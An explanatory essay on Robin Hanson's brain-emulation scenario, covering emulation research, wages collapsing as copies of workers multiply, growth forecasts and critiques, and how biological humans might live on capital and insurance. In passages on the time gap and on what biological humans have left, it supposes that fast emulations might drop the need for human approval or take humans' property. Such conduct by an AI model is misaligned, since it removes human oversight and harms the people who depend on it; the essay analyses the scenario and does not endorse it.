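# Biological humans as retirees beside much faster emulated minds

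## Emulated minds a thousand times faster than people

A brain emulation is a working computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in very fine detail, add models of how each kind of cell handles signals, and run the result as software. A good enough copy would have the person's memories, want much the same things and be able to do the same work. Nobody has yet made an emulation of a person. Futurists and science-fiction writers have long discussed the possibility, and the most detailed attempt to work out its social consequences is *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016). The book describes a world in which emulations, or "ems", typically think about a thousand times faster than we do and take over nearly all paid work. Biological humans live on what they own. Their comfort would depend on their property, to a degree that few people's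 does now, and on how they are treated by ems that experience about a thousand years in each calendar year.

### Emulation and imitation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines emulation more strictly than simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

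An emulation of a good lawyer would bring all her competence to an unfamiliar case, along with her habits, loyalties and fears, while an imitation of her would likely fail on the first case unlike those it learned from. Because emulations keep these human traits, Hanson can apply ordinary findings about people, from economics and the other social sciences, to a society that contains hardly any biological humans.

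Brain emulation research has so far only partly reached insects. In September 2026 Google Research and the Janelia research campus published a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map to date according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. In March a startup, Eon Systems, had already claimed that its emulation of a fly brain was steering a virtual body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports. But Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons and leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells. He concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". Lifelike movement is also weak evidence of emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes a roundworm's wiring that walks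 a virtual fly's body very realistically once a trained network links the two. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a January 2026 essay, reports that a team at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion human neurons in 2024, with wiring that it guessed at from an MRI scan. After a year of studying the matter, the essay's author thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades.

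### Hanson's scenario

The scenario rests on several assumptions. Emulations become cheap to make within perhaps a century, and they are easy to copy and to run at different speeds. Nobody understands brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks, so emulations stay recognisably human. Markets are mostly competitive, with little regulation. Other kinds of artificial intelligence are still less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so employers want human-like labour for a substantial period.

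The last assumption, that emulations will arrive before artificial general intelligence, now looks the weakest. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists early in 2025. The respondents rated brain simulations as the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected machine-learning systems to become conscious first, and 89% thought it unlikely that any conscious computer system would arrive before artificial general intelligence. If an emulation of a person would be conscious, most of them therefore expected general intelligence to come before emulation, the reverse of Hanson's order. In a passage that appears in Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand". Given his key assumptions,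 he expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations, and without them in at least 10%.

In the scenario, most of the economic effects come from copying. A company that wants a thousand programmers today has to find a thousand people. With emulations, it could find one very able and hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times, an example from Slate Star Codex, where Scott Alexander reviewed the book. Each copy starts with her memories and skill, then diverges. Suppose the hardware to run one copy rents for a dollar an hour and the job pays five. Whoever controls the right to copy her can profit by making more copies, but each one adds to the supply of programmers and lowers the wage. Copying stops when another copy would barely earn its own running costs.

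One person's copies could in theory hold out for higher wages if no one else's could do the job, but Hanson thinks it would take few rivals to prevent this. By the time about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers can offer about 1,000 useful mental tweaks, he expects almost all wages to have fallen to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its utilities. Governments could prevent this fall by restricting copies everywhere at once, but they would need strong global coordination and intrusive surveillance, which he thinks hard to manage. Emulations would be poor, but they could live in comfortable virtual surroundings without hunger, sickness or physical pain. They would work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Short-lived copies called spurs would do most of the work, starting in the morning, doing one task and then ending or retiring.

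Biological humans cannot compete at such wages, because a body needs food and shelter and an emulation needs only its share of a computer. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), the interviewer raised the possibility that people would keep some jobs, as they have after every earlier wave of machinery. Hanson replied that traditional machines are very different from people, so each is better at many tasks. Emulations, he argued, are so much like people that they are close substitutes, and if they are better at any jobs they are probably better at almost all. He concluded that all humans must quickly retire. The argument seems sound for work that employers buy for its results. It is weaker for services that customers want specifically from a biological human, though those seem unlikely to support a whole population.

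The emulations gather in a few very dense cities because the speed of light limits how quickly they can communicate. A person's reaction time is roughly a tenth of a second. For a mind that runs a thousand times faster, it is a tenth of a millisecond, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. This matches the book's claim that emulations at that speed have to be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Any that move further away can no longer converse normally with their colleagues. The hardware is therefore concentrated in tall, hot city centres, where cooling pipes take up about half of the volume. Biological humans keep the rest of the Earth, at least for a while.

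Hanson estimates that the era of emulated minds would last a year or two by the calendar. He bases this on the three eras of human history so far, which are foraging, farming and industry. The economy grew much faster in each era than in the one before, and the trend suggests that an era in which it doubles in less than a month would end in a year or two. Three eras are weak evidence for a trend, and Hanson does not claim to know what would follow the fourth. "Something else may happen, I know not what," he told MIT IDE.

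The transition could also start abruptly. In the same interview he said that the change was not near but might take only five years once it appeared. How much warning people get depends on which of three technologies is ready last. If computers are last, everyone sees emulations coming and the transition is broad. If models of brain cells are last, emulations arrive suddenly and by surprise. On present evidence, the models do seem to be furthest behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can map the structure of ever larger brains but still have only sparse recordings of single cells at work in them. Computers also have a long way to go, so the order could easily change.

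### Why speed has a price, and slowness a discount

A biological brain's chemistry fixes its speed. Engineers can speed up an emulation by spreading its calculations over more processors, because a brain's many parts work in parallel. Doubling the speed takes about twice the computing power and costs about twice as much. Hanson thinks this proportion probably holds at least from a million times slower than human speed to a million times faster.

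Computing is not the only cost. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, sets out his reasoning on the other large item, which is memory. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben she uses twice the computing power, but it takes about the same amount of storage to hold her mind as his. Write *s* for the speed-up, the number of subjective years that an emulation lives per calendar year, *c* for the cost of a calendar year's computing at human speed, and *M* for the cost of a year's storage. Then

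cost per calendar year = *M* + *c* × *s*

cost per subjective year = *M*/*s* + *c*

At any ordinary speed the storage term is tiny, so a subjective year costs about *c* regardless of speed, though a faster emulation costs more per calendar year. An employer who needs a thousand years of work done in one year can hire a thousand emulations at human speed or one emulation at a speed-up of 1,000 for about the same money. The single fast mind is worth more for work that has to happen in sequence, such as designing a large program or managing a changing project.

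Employers have less reason to go far beyond 1,000 than that reasoning suggests, partly because faster workers have fewer colleagues within reach. The 15 kilometres shrink to 1.5 at a speed-up of 10,000 and to 15 metres at a million. A worker also gains little by finishing early if the next step depends on someone slower or on a physical process that can't be hurried. One objection is that a fast emulation could slow down only for meetings, and that even a small patch of a dense city would hold plenty of company. There is also a reason not to run much slower than 1,000. Jobs change as the economy grows, and below a speed-up of about 1,000 emulations' jobs would change before their careers were over. At 1,000 times human speed, a working life of one subjective century takes 36.5 calendar days.

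None of this gives a precise figure. Hanson expects speeds to vary widely, with managers and programmers near the top, and typical speeds to rise at first and later fall. One thousand is a convenient standard case, but it is far beyond anything that now exists. The Fudan simulation used 14,000 graphics processors and, according to Asimov Press, ran at 1/120 of biological speed. The same crude model would have to run 120,000 times faster to reach a thousand times biological speed.

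Because the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, a retired emulation can make its savings last by slowing down. Minds grow less flexible with experience, so after one or a few subjective centuries an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones and has to stop work. It has saved very little by then, since its wages barely covered its hardware. Slate Star Codex gives an example in which a year at human speed costs $100 and a retiring emulation has $10. At one thousandth of human speed, the hardware costs ten cents a year, and $10 invested at 1% earns ten cents a year, so the emulation can run forever. In general, the speed a retired emulation can afford indefinitely, as a multiple of human speed, is its yearly investment return divided by the yearly cost of running at human speed.

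Once an emulated mind runs so slowly that memory is the main expense, halving its speed again saves almost nothing. Grace reports Hanson's middle estimate, based on hardware prices at the time, that the slowest emulations would run at about one ten-billionth of human speed. Such a retiree would experience about six thousandths of a second of a two-year era, a rate at which Grace says "immortality looks a lot like dying."

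Even the less extreme version is risky because it depends on the outside world staying stable. The retiree in the $10 example lives through one subjective week in about nineteen calendar years. If the era ends after two years because a war or something else switches off the computers, that retiree will have had between seventeen and eighteen hours of retirement. Running slowly lowers the cost of each calendar year, but it also exposes the retiree to more danger per subjective year, because more calendar time passes. Hanson notes that biological humans are in the same position, since they too are slow and depend on a civilisation that changes much faster than they do.

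### The time gap

At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulated mind experiences 1,000 years of subjective time in each calendar year. Such conversions are simple to calculate, but their results are hard to keep in mind.

| Calendar time | Subjective time at a speed-up of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One second | about 17 minutes |
| One hour | about 42 days |
| A night's sleep (8 hours) | 333 days |
| One day | about 2.7 years |
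| A 90-day legal deadline | about 246 years |
| One year | 1,000 years |
| A four-year term of office | 4,000 years |

Spoken conversation would be impractical, because a sentence that takes a biological human five seconds to say would take the emulation 83 minutes to hear. Writing would work better, since the emulation can do other things between messages. But if the human takes ten minutes to read a message and answer it, the emulation waits about a week, in which it may have consulted experts, tried out several replies and changed its mind. This extra time would be an enormous advantage in work that rewards preparation, such as a lawsuit or the drafting of a contract. It would not help with a fact that only the human knows, or make crops ripen sooner. A review in Reason, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, therefore goes too far in concluding that an emulation with years to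 work on a problem will always beat a human who has only a day.

Negotiation also suffers because the parties change while it is under way. When a human asks for a night to sleep on an offer, the emulations wait most of a year. Two weeks of talks take 38 years on their side, and over a 90-day deadline the emulation who made the offer would finish a hundred-year career, and so would a successor. By the time the human signs, the emulations across the table may know of the original bargain only from the file. The reasons for its terms may no longer apply, and the firm that wanted it may no longer exist. Contracts between people today already outlive those who signed them, but here one signatory may have lived only a week since the bargain was made.

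The mismatch is wider still for lawmaking. If a parliament takes six months to pass a bill, the emulations experience a wait of 500 years, and an annual budget comes once in a millennium of their time. A legislature of biological humans could not follow events in the emulations' cities, let alone steer them in detail. At best it could set general rules in advance and hope that someone applied them. The emulations would have to make most of their own law at their own pace. Their institutions might also give slow voters little weight. Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly, since copies are cheap to make, and that votes in proportion to speed seem feasible. If speed-weighted voting covered everyone, a biological human would have one thousandth of a typical emulation's vote.

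Slower emulations could relay messages between biological humans and the fast cities. An emulation can change speed by moving to different hardware, and in the book speeds cluster at levels about eight times apart. Three such steps up from human speed give a speed-up of 512, which is close to the standard case. In a chain of intermediaries at 8, 64 and 512 times human speed, each would run eight times faster than the party below it. If a human took a minute to answer, the first intermediary would experience an eight-minute wait, which is tedious but workable, at least in writing.

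A fast emulation could also copy itself, run the copy at human speed and send it to the meeting. Slate Star Codex describes the reverse case, in which a worker running at 10,000 times human speed misses a singer who runs at 100 times, and occasionally pays for a fast copy of her to keep him company. Running a copy at human speed costs about a thousandth as much per calendar day as running the original, so money is no obstacle, but the copy's knowledge goes out of date. After an hour's meeting, the copy reports to an original who has lived another 42 days. After a month of negotiation, the original is 82 years older and probably near the end of a career, and the copy may return to find other people in charge.

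Retired emulations might serve better as permanent intermediaries. Some would run at about human speed anyway, and they would remember the world of the fast emulations and have time to talk. They could explain each side to the other and spare the fast emulations the boredom of waiting, but they couldn't shorten the delay. Whenever a decision needs a biological human's approval, the fast emulations still have to wait for the human to give it. A society that finds this wait intolerable has a motive to stop requiring human approval.

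### What biological humans have left

Hanson calls biological humans marginal to the emulations' world. Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), found the word bizarre for people whom the book describes as comfortably retired on their investments. Both descriptions could be true. Most adults today get security from both paid work and what they own. A worker with no savings can still withhold labour, change employers or retrain. In the emulations' economy nobody needs biological humans' labour, so a strike by them would go unnoticed. They would also vote and fight at a thousandth of the emulations' speed.

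Once wages collapse, biological humans are left with their property: shares in the firms that run the emulations, land, bonds, patents, and claims on pensions or governments that own such things. Someone with enough of it could live well through the entire era without learning anything about how the emulations' cities work, while someone with none would have nothing to sell and would depend on gifts. How biological humans fare therefore depends on what they own at the start and whether they keep it. They have to keep it for only a year or two of their own time, but the emulations, who could presumably take it if they chose to, would have to respect their ownership for what they experience as one to two thousand years.

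## How human wealth would grow once wages collapse

Hanson worked out the economics of the retirees' position long before *The Age of Em*. His 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds machines, including emulations, that can do any human job to a standard model of economic growth. He used the model to derive a wage, a growth rate, and a condition under which biological humans grow richer even though nobody needs their work.

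### Why wages first rise and then collapse

The model starts from a production function, a formula for what an economy can make from its inputs:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵅ × *K*ᵝ × *M*ᵞ

*Y* is yearly output, *A* the general level of technology, *L* labour, *M* ordinary computers and *K* all other capital, from factories to people's education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by about α%. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Because the inputs multiply one another, more computers make an hour of labour more valuable. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only about 70%. This allows for inputs such as land, whose supply is fixed.

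Hanson then splits labour into humans, *H*, and the machines that can replace them, *U*, and adds the two together, so employers don't care which they hire. The human population grows by 1.5% a year, while anyone can buy another machine worker at a price *P*, which halves every two years along with the price of computer hardware.

As long as *P* is very high, nobody buys machine workers. Under competition, each human earns what one more worker would add to output, which is α*Y*/*H*, or a quarter of output per person. Wages therefore rise with output per person, and better machines of any kind raise them, as they have for most of the industrial era.

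Once machine workers are cheap enough, investors keep buying them until each one earns only what it costs to own. An owner has to cover the interest on the purchase price and also the loss in value as newer machines get cheaper, so

wage = *P* × (interest rate + yearly rate at which *P* falls)

Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000, its price halves every two years, and interest is 5%. The price falls at a continuous rate of about 35% a year, so the machine has to earn about $40,000 a year to cover interest and depreciation. A human who does the same work can't earn more than that. Two years later the machine costs $50,000 and the wage is $20,000, and after ten years the wage is $1,250.

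The same assumptions give the growth rate of the whole economy:

growth = (growth of *A* + α × growth of *H* + γ × rate at which *P* falls) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

If technology improves by 1% a year, output at first grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can replace people, labour behaves like computer hardware, so its weight of 0.25 moves from the human term to the hardware term. Output then grows by (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) ÷ 0.23, or about 45% a year, and doubles every 18 months. The number of machine workers grows faster than output, at about 80% a year, so output per worker falls.

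Hanson notes that human income can still rise quickly "if humans retain a constant fraction of capital". That capital has to include the machine workers, whether humans own them outright or lend the money to make them. A woman might earn $40,000 in wages and $10,000 from investments when the change begins. After two years her wage is $20,000 and her investments bring in about $25,000, so she is a little worse off. After six years her wage is $5,000 and her investments bring in about $149,000, though she has to reinvest much of that income to keep her fraction. A neighbour who had the same job and no investments has only the $5,000 wage.

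Hanson also worked out a version in which machines take over one type of job after another. Growth speeds up more gradually in that version, but the change can still be quick. In one example, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years, which leaves people little time to turn earnings into capital. In another variation, customers insist on human service for work that accounts for 5% of output. Human wages drop to a fifth of their old level, then rise with the economy, which doubles every 27 months. Wages would recover this way only if owners kept spending the same fraction of their rapidly growing income on human service.

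Wages follow a similar pattern in newer models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a study by the economists Korinek and Suh, in whose main scenario wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. The growth rate is much less certain. Hanson assumed that capital never wears out and that new machines start work the instant someone pays for them. Both assumptions raise the estimated growth rate, but he also held the pace of technical progress fixed, which lowers it. When he let technology improve with experience, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated without limit. We can learn little about any real economy from a result that depends so heavily on the third decimal place, and Hanson sensibly kept to the cautious version.

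### The case for doubling every month

The monthly doubling in *The Age of Em* comes from a separate argument about history, which Hanson sets out in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum. Foragers' numbers doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming economies doubled every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming. If another such change multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

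The article gives a doubling time of a week to a month, which is shorter than its own figures imply. That range is closer to the result of Hanson's earlier statistical study, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the early estimates are really population estimates, and very few cover the forager era. One fit treats the eras as separate economies that add up, and it puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The other lets the eras help or displace one another and gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, assuming that industry's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years and that world growth is still speeding up towards that rate.

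Hanson preferred the second method, which fitted slightly better, with an average error of 1.7% against 1.8%, but its forecasts have been less accurate. When he fitted both methods to data ending in 1900, the first predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century and the second predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The second method also places the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when its formula implies that world output should be growing by about 5.5% a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* puts the historical trend at 2.07%.

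Hanson has usually been careful about how much he claims from this history. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he wrote that it "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. On his blog he complained that the magazine had printed "I expect" where his last draft had "may". In the growth-model paper, he also mentioned a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened. One participant in the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built his own statistical model, thought the data so bad that fancy mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal argument.

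There are better reasons to expect some large acceleration, though none of them supports the specific figure of a month. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a replacement for labour would affect every industry at once, while a breakthrough in energy or transport affects a small part of the economy. A factory could produce emulations far faster than parents can raise and educate children. Computing costs have long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and a larger computer industry would probably speed up that decline.

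### Would bottlenecks prevent it?

Caplan rejects the forecast. "The global economy will never double in size annually, much less monthly," he wrote at Econlib, because too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks stand in the way. He thinks zoning alone could be enough to prevent it. He also argues, against Hanson, that almost all fantastic claims turn out to be false, so a claim this large should start with a tiny probability that a few weak arguments can't raise much. Even if emulations arrive, he considers one in a million a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling.

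In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that people could have said the same about the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. He argued that obstacles did delay those jumps until people overcame them, and that there is a strong incentive to overcome them because the first city or nation to do so might quickly dominate the world. Caplan replied that monthly doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since faster change runs into more of them. He predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

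Earlier jumps show that growth can speed up sharply, but they are weaker evidence that it could reach monthly doubling. A well-fed human population can double within a generation, but farming societies took 900 years, so their growth was far below the limit set by human reproduction. For an economy to double every month, its power stations, mines and chip factories would have to produce their own equivalents in a month, and no industry has come close to that. It may be physically possible, since bacteria can double in under an hour. In a comment below Caplan's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year, and nothing on Caplan's list is clearly such a bottleneck.

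Some of the political bottlenecks would also ease. If emulations ran the planning office at 1,000 times human speed, an application that now takes a year of deliberation would take about nine hours, plus any time spent waiting for a biological human to sign it.

Hanson himself made a bottleneck argument in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). He pointed out that even nearly free electricity generation would change little at first, because consumers pay mostly for transporting the electricity. He concluded that a single technology was unlikely to bring very fast growth quickly unless it improved almost every form of capital. Emulations come closer to meeting this condition than any earlier invention, because labour goes into making almost everything.

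Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since made the bottleneck argument more precise in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which treats production as a chain of tasks that are all essential. With ten equally important tasks that substitute poorly for one another, output might rise tenfold and then stop if nine became free and the tenth stayed as scarce as before. This figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of one half, where the elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Hanson's production function assumes an elasticity of one, so enough computers can make up for a shortage of anything else. His growth rates would be lower if he had treated some inputs as weak links.

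Jones and Tonetti's own forecasts are much slower than Hanson's. If automation continues as it has in American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones and Tonetti call the numbers preliminary. To measure past automation, they asked an AI research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they describe as "heroic". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even their fast case is too slow, with growth reaching 13% by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

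In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks that only people can do slow growth, and growth explodes once machines take over the last of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise cites full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Emulations in Hanson's scenario meet this condition almost by definition, so accepting his premise of cheap emulations means accepting most of what this kind of model requires. The law could preserve a bottleneck by reserving some tasks for biological humans. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight would hold growth back.

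Once labour no longer limits growth, the pace depends on physical capital. *The AI industrial explosion* argues that growth is limited by how fast the economy's equipment can reproduce itself. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with present physical technology and abundant machine thinking, robots could double their numbers in about a year. Better technology could shorten this. The one-year estimate is close to the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's cautious model, although the two methods have little in common.

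Doubling about once a year therefore seems defensible if cheap emulations can do all human work, and Caplan's "never" looks too confident. Monthly doubling is possible, but there is little evidence for it, and it would need factories and energy supplies that nobody knows how to build. It is also the rate Hanson's retirees would face in his main scenario, and it makes the demands on human investors easiest to see.

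### What it takes to keep a constant share

An economy that doubles every month is 2¹², or 4,096, times as large after a year. This is a continuous growth rate of 12 × ln 2, or about 830% per year. Wealth growing at that rate gains about 2.3% every day. Hanson argued in *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) that abundant labour raises the return on capital, and in the IEEE Spectrum article he expected owners' wealth and interest rates to rise roughly in step with the economy. An ordinary investor could then share in the growth without special skill by holding a typical mix of assets and reinvesting the returns.

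"Roughly" leaves room for a large loss, however. Let *r* be the return that biological humans earn and *c* the fraction of their wealth that they consume or pay in tax, both per year. Their wealth grows at the rate *r* − *c*, and all wealth together grows at *g*. The human share *s* (the letter no longer stands for speed-up) then changes according to

*ds*/*dt* = (*r* − *c* − *g*)*s*

and after *t* years it is the starting share multiplied by *e* to the power (*r* − *c* − *g*)*t*. The share stays constant only if *r* − *c* equals *g*. Suppose *r* − *c* is 5% short, at about 7.9 instead of 8.3. The difference is 0.42 per year, and *e* to the power −0.42 is 0.66, so after a year humans own about 66% of the share they began with. Their wealth has still grown about 2,700 times.

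| How far *r* − *c* falls short of *g* | Human share after one year, compared with the start | After two years | Human wealth after one year, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortfall | 100% | 100% | 4,096 times |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | about 3,770 times |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | about 2,700 times |
| 10% | 44% | 19% | about 1,780 times |
| 25% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 512 times |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% | 64 times |

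If the economy doubles every month, it doubles twelve times in a year, while investors whose growth rate is 5% lower double their money 11.4 times. Each doubling an investor misses halves their share of total wealth. Leaving money idle for a month misses one doubling. An investor who holds only cash for the whole year misses all twelve and ends with 1/4,096 of their original share, even if the cash buys as much as before.

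Most people would be satisfied if their wealth grew 64-fold in a year, so a shrinking share of the economy is no hardship in itself. It matters for buying things that don't multiply with the economy, especially land, and for influence over how the emulations' society treats its owners. Ordinary spending is an unlikely cause of the shrinking share, because humans would have to consume 42% of their wealth every year to produce the 5% case. Lower returns, whether from taxes, fraud or bad management, are a far greater danger, since a small percentage of an 830% return is a large amount of money.

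### Saving and interest when a month lasts 83 years

Biological humans would be living through the fastest growth in history, but typical emulations would consider the same economy almost stagnant. At a speed-up of 1,000, a calendar month is about 83 subjective years, so an economy that doubles monthly grows by 0.83% per subjective year. In Hanson's model, today's world economy grows by 4.3% a year. An emulation that worked for a subjective century would see output somewhat more than double. If the economy doubled only once a calendar year, a doubling would take 1,000 subjective years, slightly longer than it took in the farming era.

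The same conversion applies to interest. A return of 830% a year, enormous for a human saver, gives a fast emulation only 0.83% per subjective year. If it saves $1,000 at the start of a career of a hundred subjective years, it has about $2,300 at the end. That return gives even an emulation with money to spare little incentive to save.

Hanson's 1998 singularity essay contains a standard rule for the return that investors demand:

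*r* = *p* + *a* × *g*

Here *p* is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year, and *g* is how fast the investors' own consumption grows. *a* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer, and Hanson puts it at about one. When their consumption grows 2% a year, investors demand a return of 5%. If human owners' consumption kept pace with monthly doubling, they would demand about 835% a year. In both cases the return exceeds growth by 3 percentage points, so an owner who consumes 3% of her wealth each year keeps a constant share.

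Those two owners would need very different spending habits. Spending 3% of wealth a year uses 60% of investment income at a 5% return, but less than 0.4% at an 835% return. A retiree who lived on half of her income, which would seem prudent today, would see her wealth grow 65 times in a year at the higher return, while her share fell to 1.6% of its original size. But very little capital would cover a fixed budget. At 835% interest, about $6,000 would pay $50,000 a year forever, provided that prices didn't rise.

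Human patience could be an advantage. If emulations discount the future by 3% per *subjective* year, as humans do per calendar year, they discount it by 3,000% per calendar year. At an interest rate of 835%, they would rather borrow than lend, and wealth would shift to those willing to wait, including biological humans and slow, retired emulations. In standard theory, the most patient owners eventually hold nearly everything, so on this reasoning the human share would rise.

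That conclusion probably relies too heavily on emulations being impatient. Hanson attributes the 3% to evolution, because a child carries only half of a parent's genes and parents therefore value resources for the next generation about half as much as resources now. An emulation that saves for its own copies has no such reason to discount the future. Groups of copies that saved patiently for one another would gradually come to own more than the rest, and firms could follow patient investment rules whatever their workers preferred. But even if other owners consumed nothing, humans who earned the same return and spent 3% of their wealth a year would lose only about 6% of their share over two years.

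The bigger difficulty may be that people save too little before emulations arrive. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and are keener to borrow. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the prospect of explosive growth from AI should therefore raise long-term interest rates well in advance. They found that long-term real rates, over 30 to 50 years, were low, and concluded that either the growth was far off or the markets were badly wrong. The prospect of emulations would also discourage saving, just when a dollar invested in shares would buy the largest stake in the new economy.

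Higher rates would also ruin savers who hold assets such as long-term bonds. A bond that pays a fixed $4 a year and costs $100 today would be worth about 48 cents once investors could earn 835% a year elsewhere. Pension funds hold large amounts of such debt, so many people who think they own a reasonable stake in the economy could lose most of it as the emulation era begins.

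## Who would own enough, and what it would buy

Hanson told MIT IDE that humans in his scenario are "collectively" rich and quickly get richer. Bryan Caplan blurred the difference between the group's wealth and each person's when he summed up a conversation with Hanson in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. Hanson had written that the few future humans who weren't robots might well keep a high average living standard. Caplan wrote that "humans will continue to have consumption well above subsistence levels", because they will own land, capital and robots as well as their own labour. But if one person in ten owned everything, the total and the average could be just as high, and the other nine would have nothing to live on once wages were gone.

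Ownership today is closer to that extreme than to an even split. According to the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of its 2026 report, the richest 10% of adults own three quarters of all wealth, and the richest 1% own 37%. The poorer half, 2.8 billion adults, own 2%. They own about €6,500 each on average, compared with around €1 million in the top 10%, according to Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). An even split would give every adult about €130,000. The average adult in North America and Oceania owns more than sixteen times as much as the average adult in sub-Saharan Africa.

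How much a person needs to own depends on the rate of return. The table uses the world's average income, about €14,000 per person, as a modest target. For the two fast-growing economies, it sets the rate of return at 3 percentage points above the growth rate, following Hanson's rule for interest.

| Yearly return on capital | Capital that yields €14,000 a year | Yearly income from €6,500 |
|---|---|---|
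| 5%, an ordinary return today | €280,000 | €325 |
| 48%, if output doubles every 18 months | about €29,000 | about €3,100 |
| 835%, if output doubles every month | about €1,700 | about €54,000 |

With monthly doubling, the average adult in the poorer half would already own enough if prices stayed the same and the whole €6,500 earned the market return. Both conditions are doubtful. Poor people's wealth is often a house, a field, some animals or cash, and many people have only debts, so they would have nothing to earn a return on. The 18-month doubling time is also easier to defend than the monthly one, and at that rate €6,500 would bring in less than a quarter of the target.

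### Insurance against the end of wages

Hanson thinks insurance is the most obviously helpful response. In his blog post *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he notes that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages and might starve without charity or insurance. He describes a scheme that needs no insurance company. It splits each share in funds that hold stocks, bonds and property from around the world into two certificates. One becomes the share if machines take most jobs before a set date, and the other does if they don't.

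Suppose a fund share costs $100, investors see a 5% chance that the jobs will go by the date, and the share would be worth the same either way. The job-loss certificate then sells for about $5 and its counterpart for about $95. A worker who spends $100 on twenty job-loss certificates gets $2,000 of fund shares if the jobs go, and nothing otherwise. Investors who buy the $95 certificates earn a slightly better return than ordinary shareholders if the jobs stay. Exactly one certificate of each pair will pay, so whoever splits the shares takes no risk. The assets are also already set aside when workers need them, whereas an ordinary insurer would probably fail if all its customers claimed at once.

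Workers would switch to certificates with later dates as each date approached. If the event began to look likely, the price of their certificates would rise, and people who lost their jobs early could sell some to live on.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but that premium covers only one year's wages. Replacing the wage permanently would take $600,000 at a 5% return, which raises the premium to $6,000 a year. The premium falls to $625 at a 48% return and to $36 at 835%. The insurance is cheap if growth becomes extremely fast, but expensive if machines take the jobs while growth stays ordinary.

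Hanson suggests defining the event as a fall in the fraction of people in the labour force from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. But if wages followed the price of machine workers down from $40,000 to $1,250 in ten years, as in the earlier example, many people might still be working for very little, and the certificates could expire worthless. A test based on wages would protect these workers better.

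Hanson also wants the prices to serve as a public warning. The price of the job-loss certificate, as a fraction of the full share price, should show how likely investors think the event is. This works only if shares would be worth about the same whether or not the event happens. If they would be worth ten times as much after machines took the jobs, a 5% chance could make the fraction about a third.

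The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse. Hanson answered that the more people had insurance, the better society would fare. But he has not persuaded anyone to set up the scheme, and he says current regulations may forbid selling such certificates to workers. He suggests that technology firms could buy them for their employees, and cities or regions for their citizens. Such purchases would help people who can't afford the premium, but children and people without a wage would still depend on someone else to buy it for them.

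### Giving everyone capital

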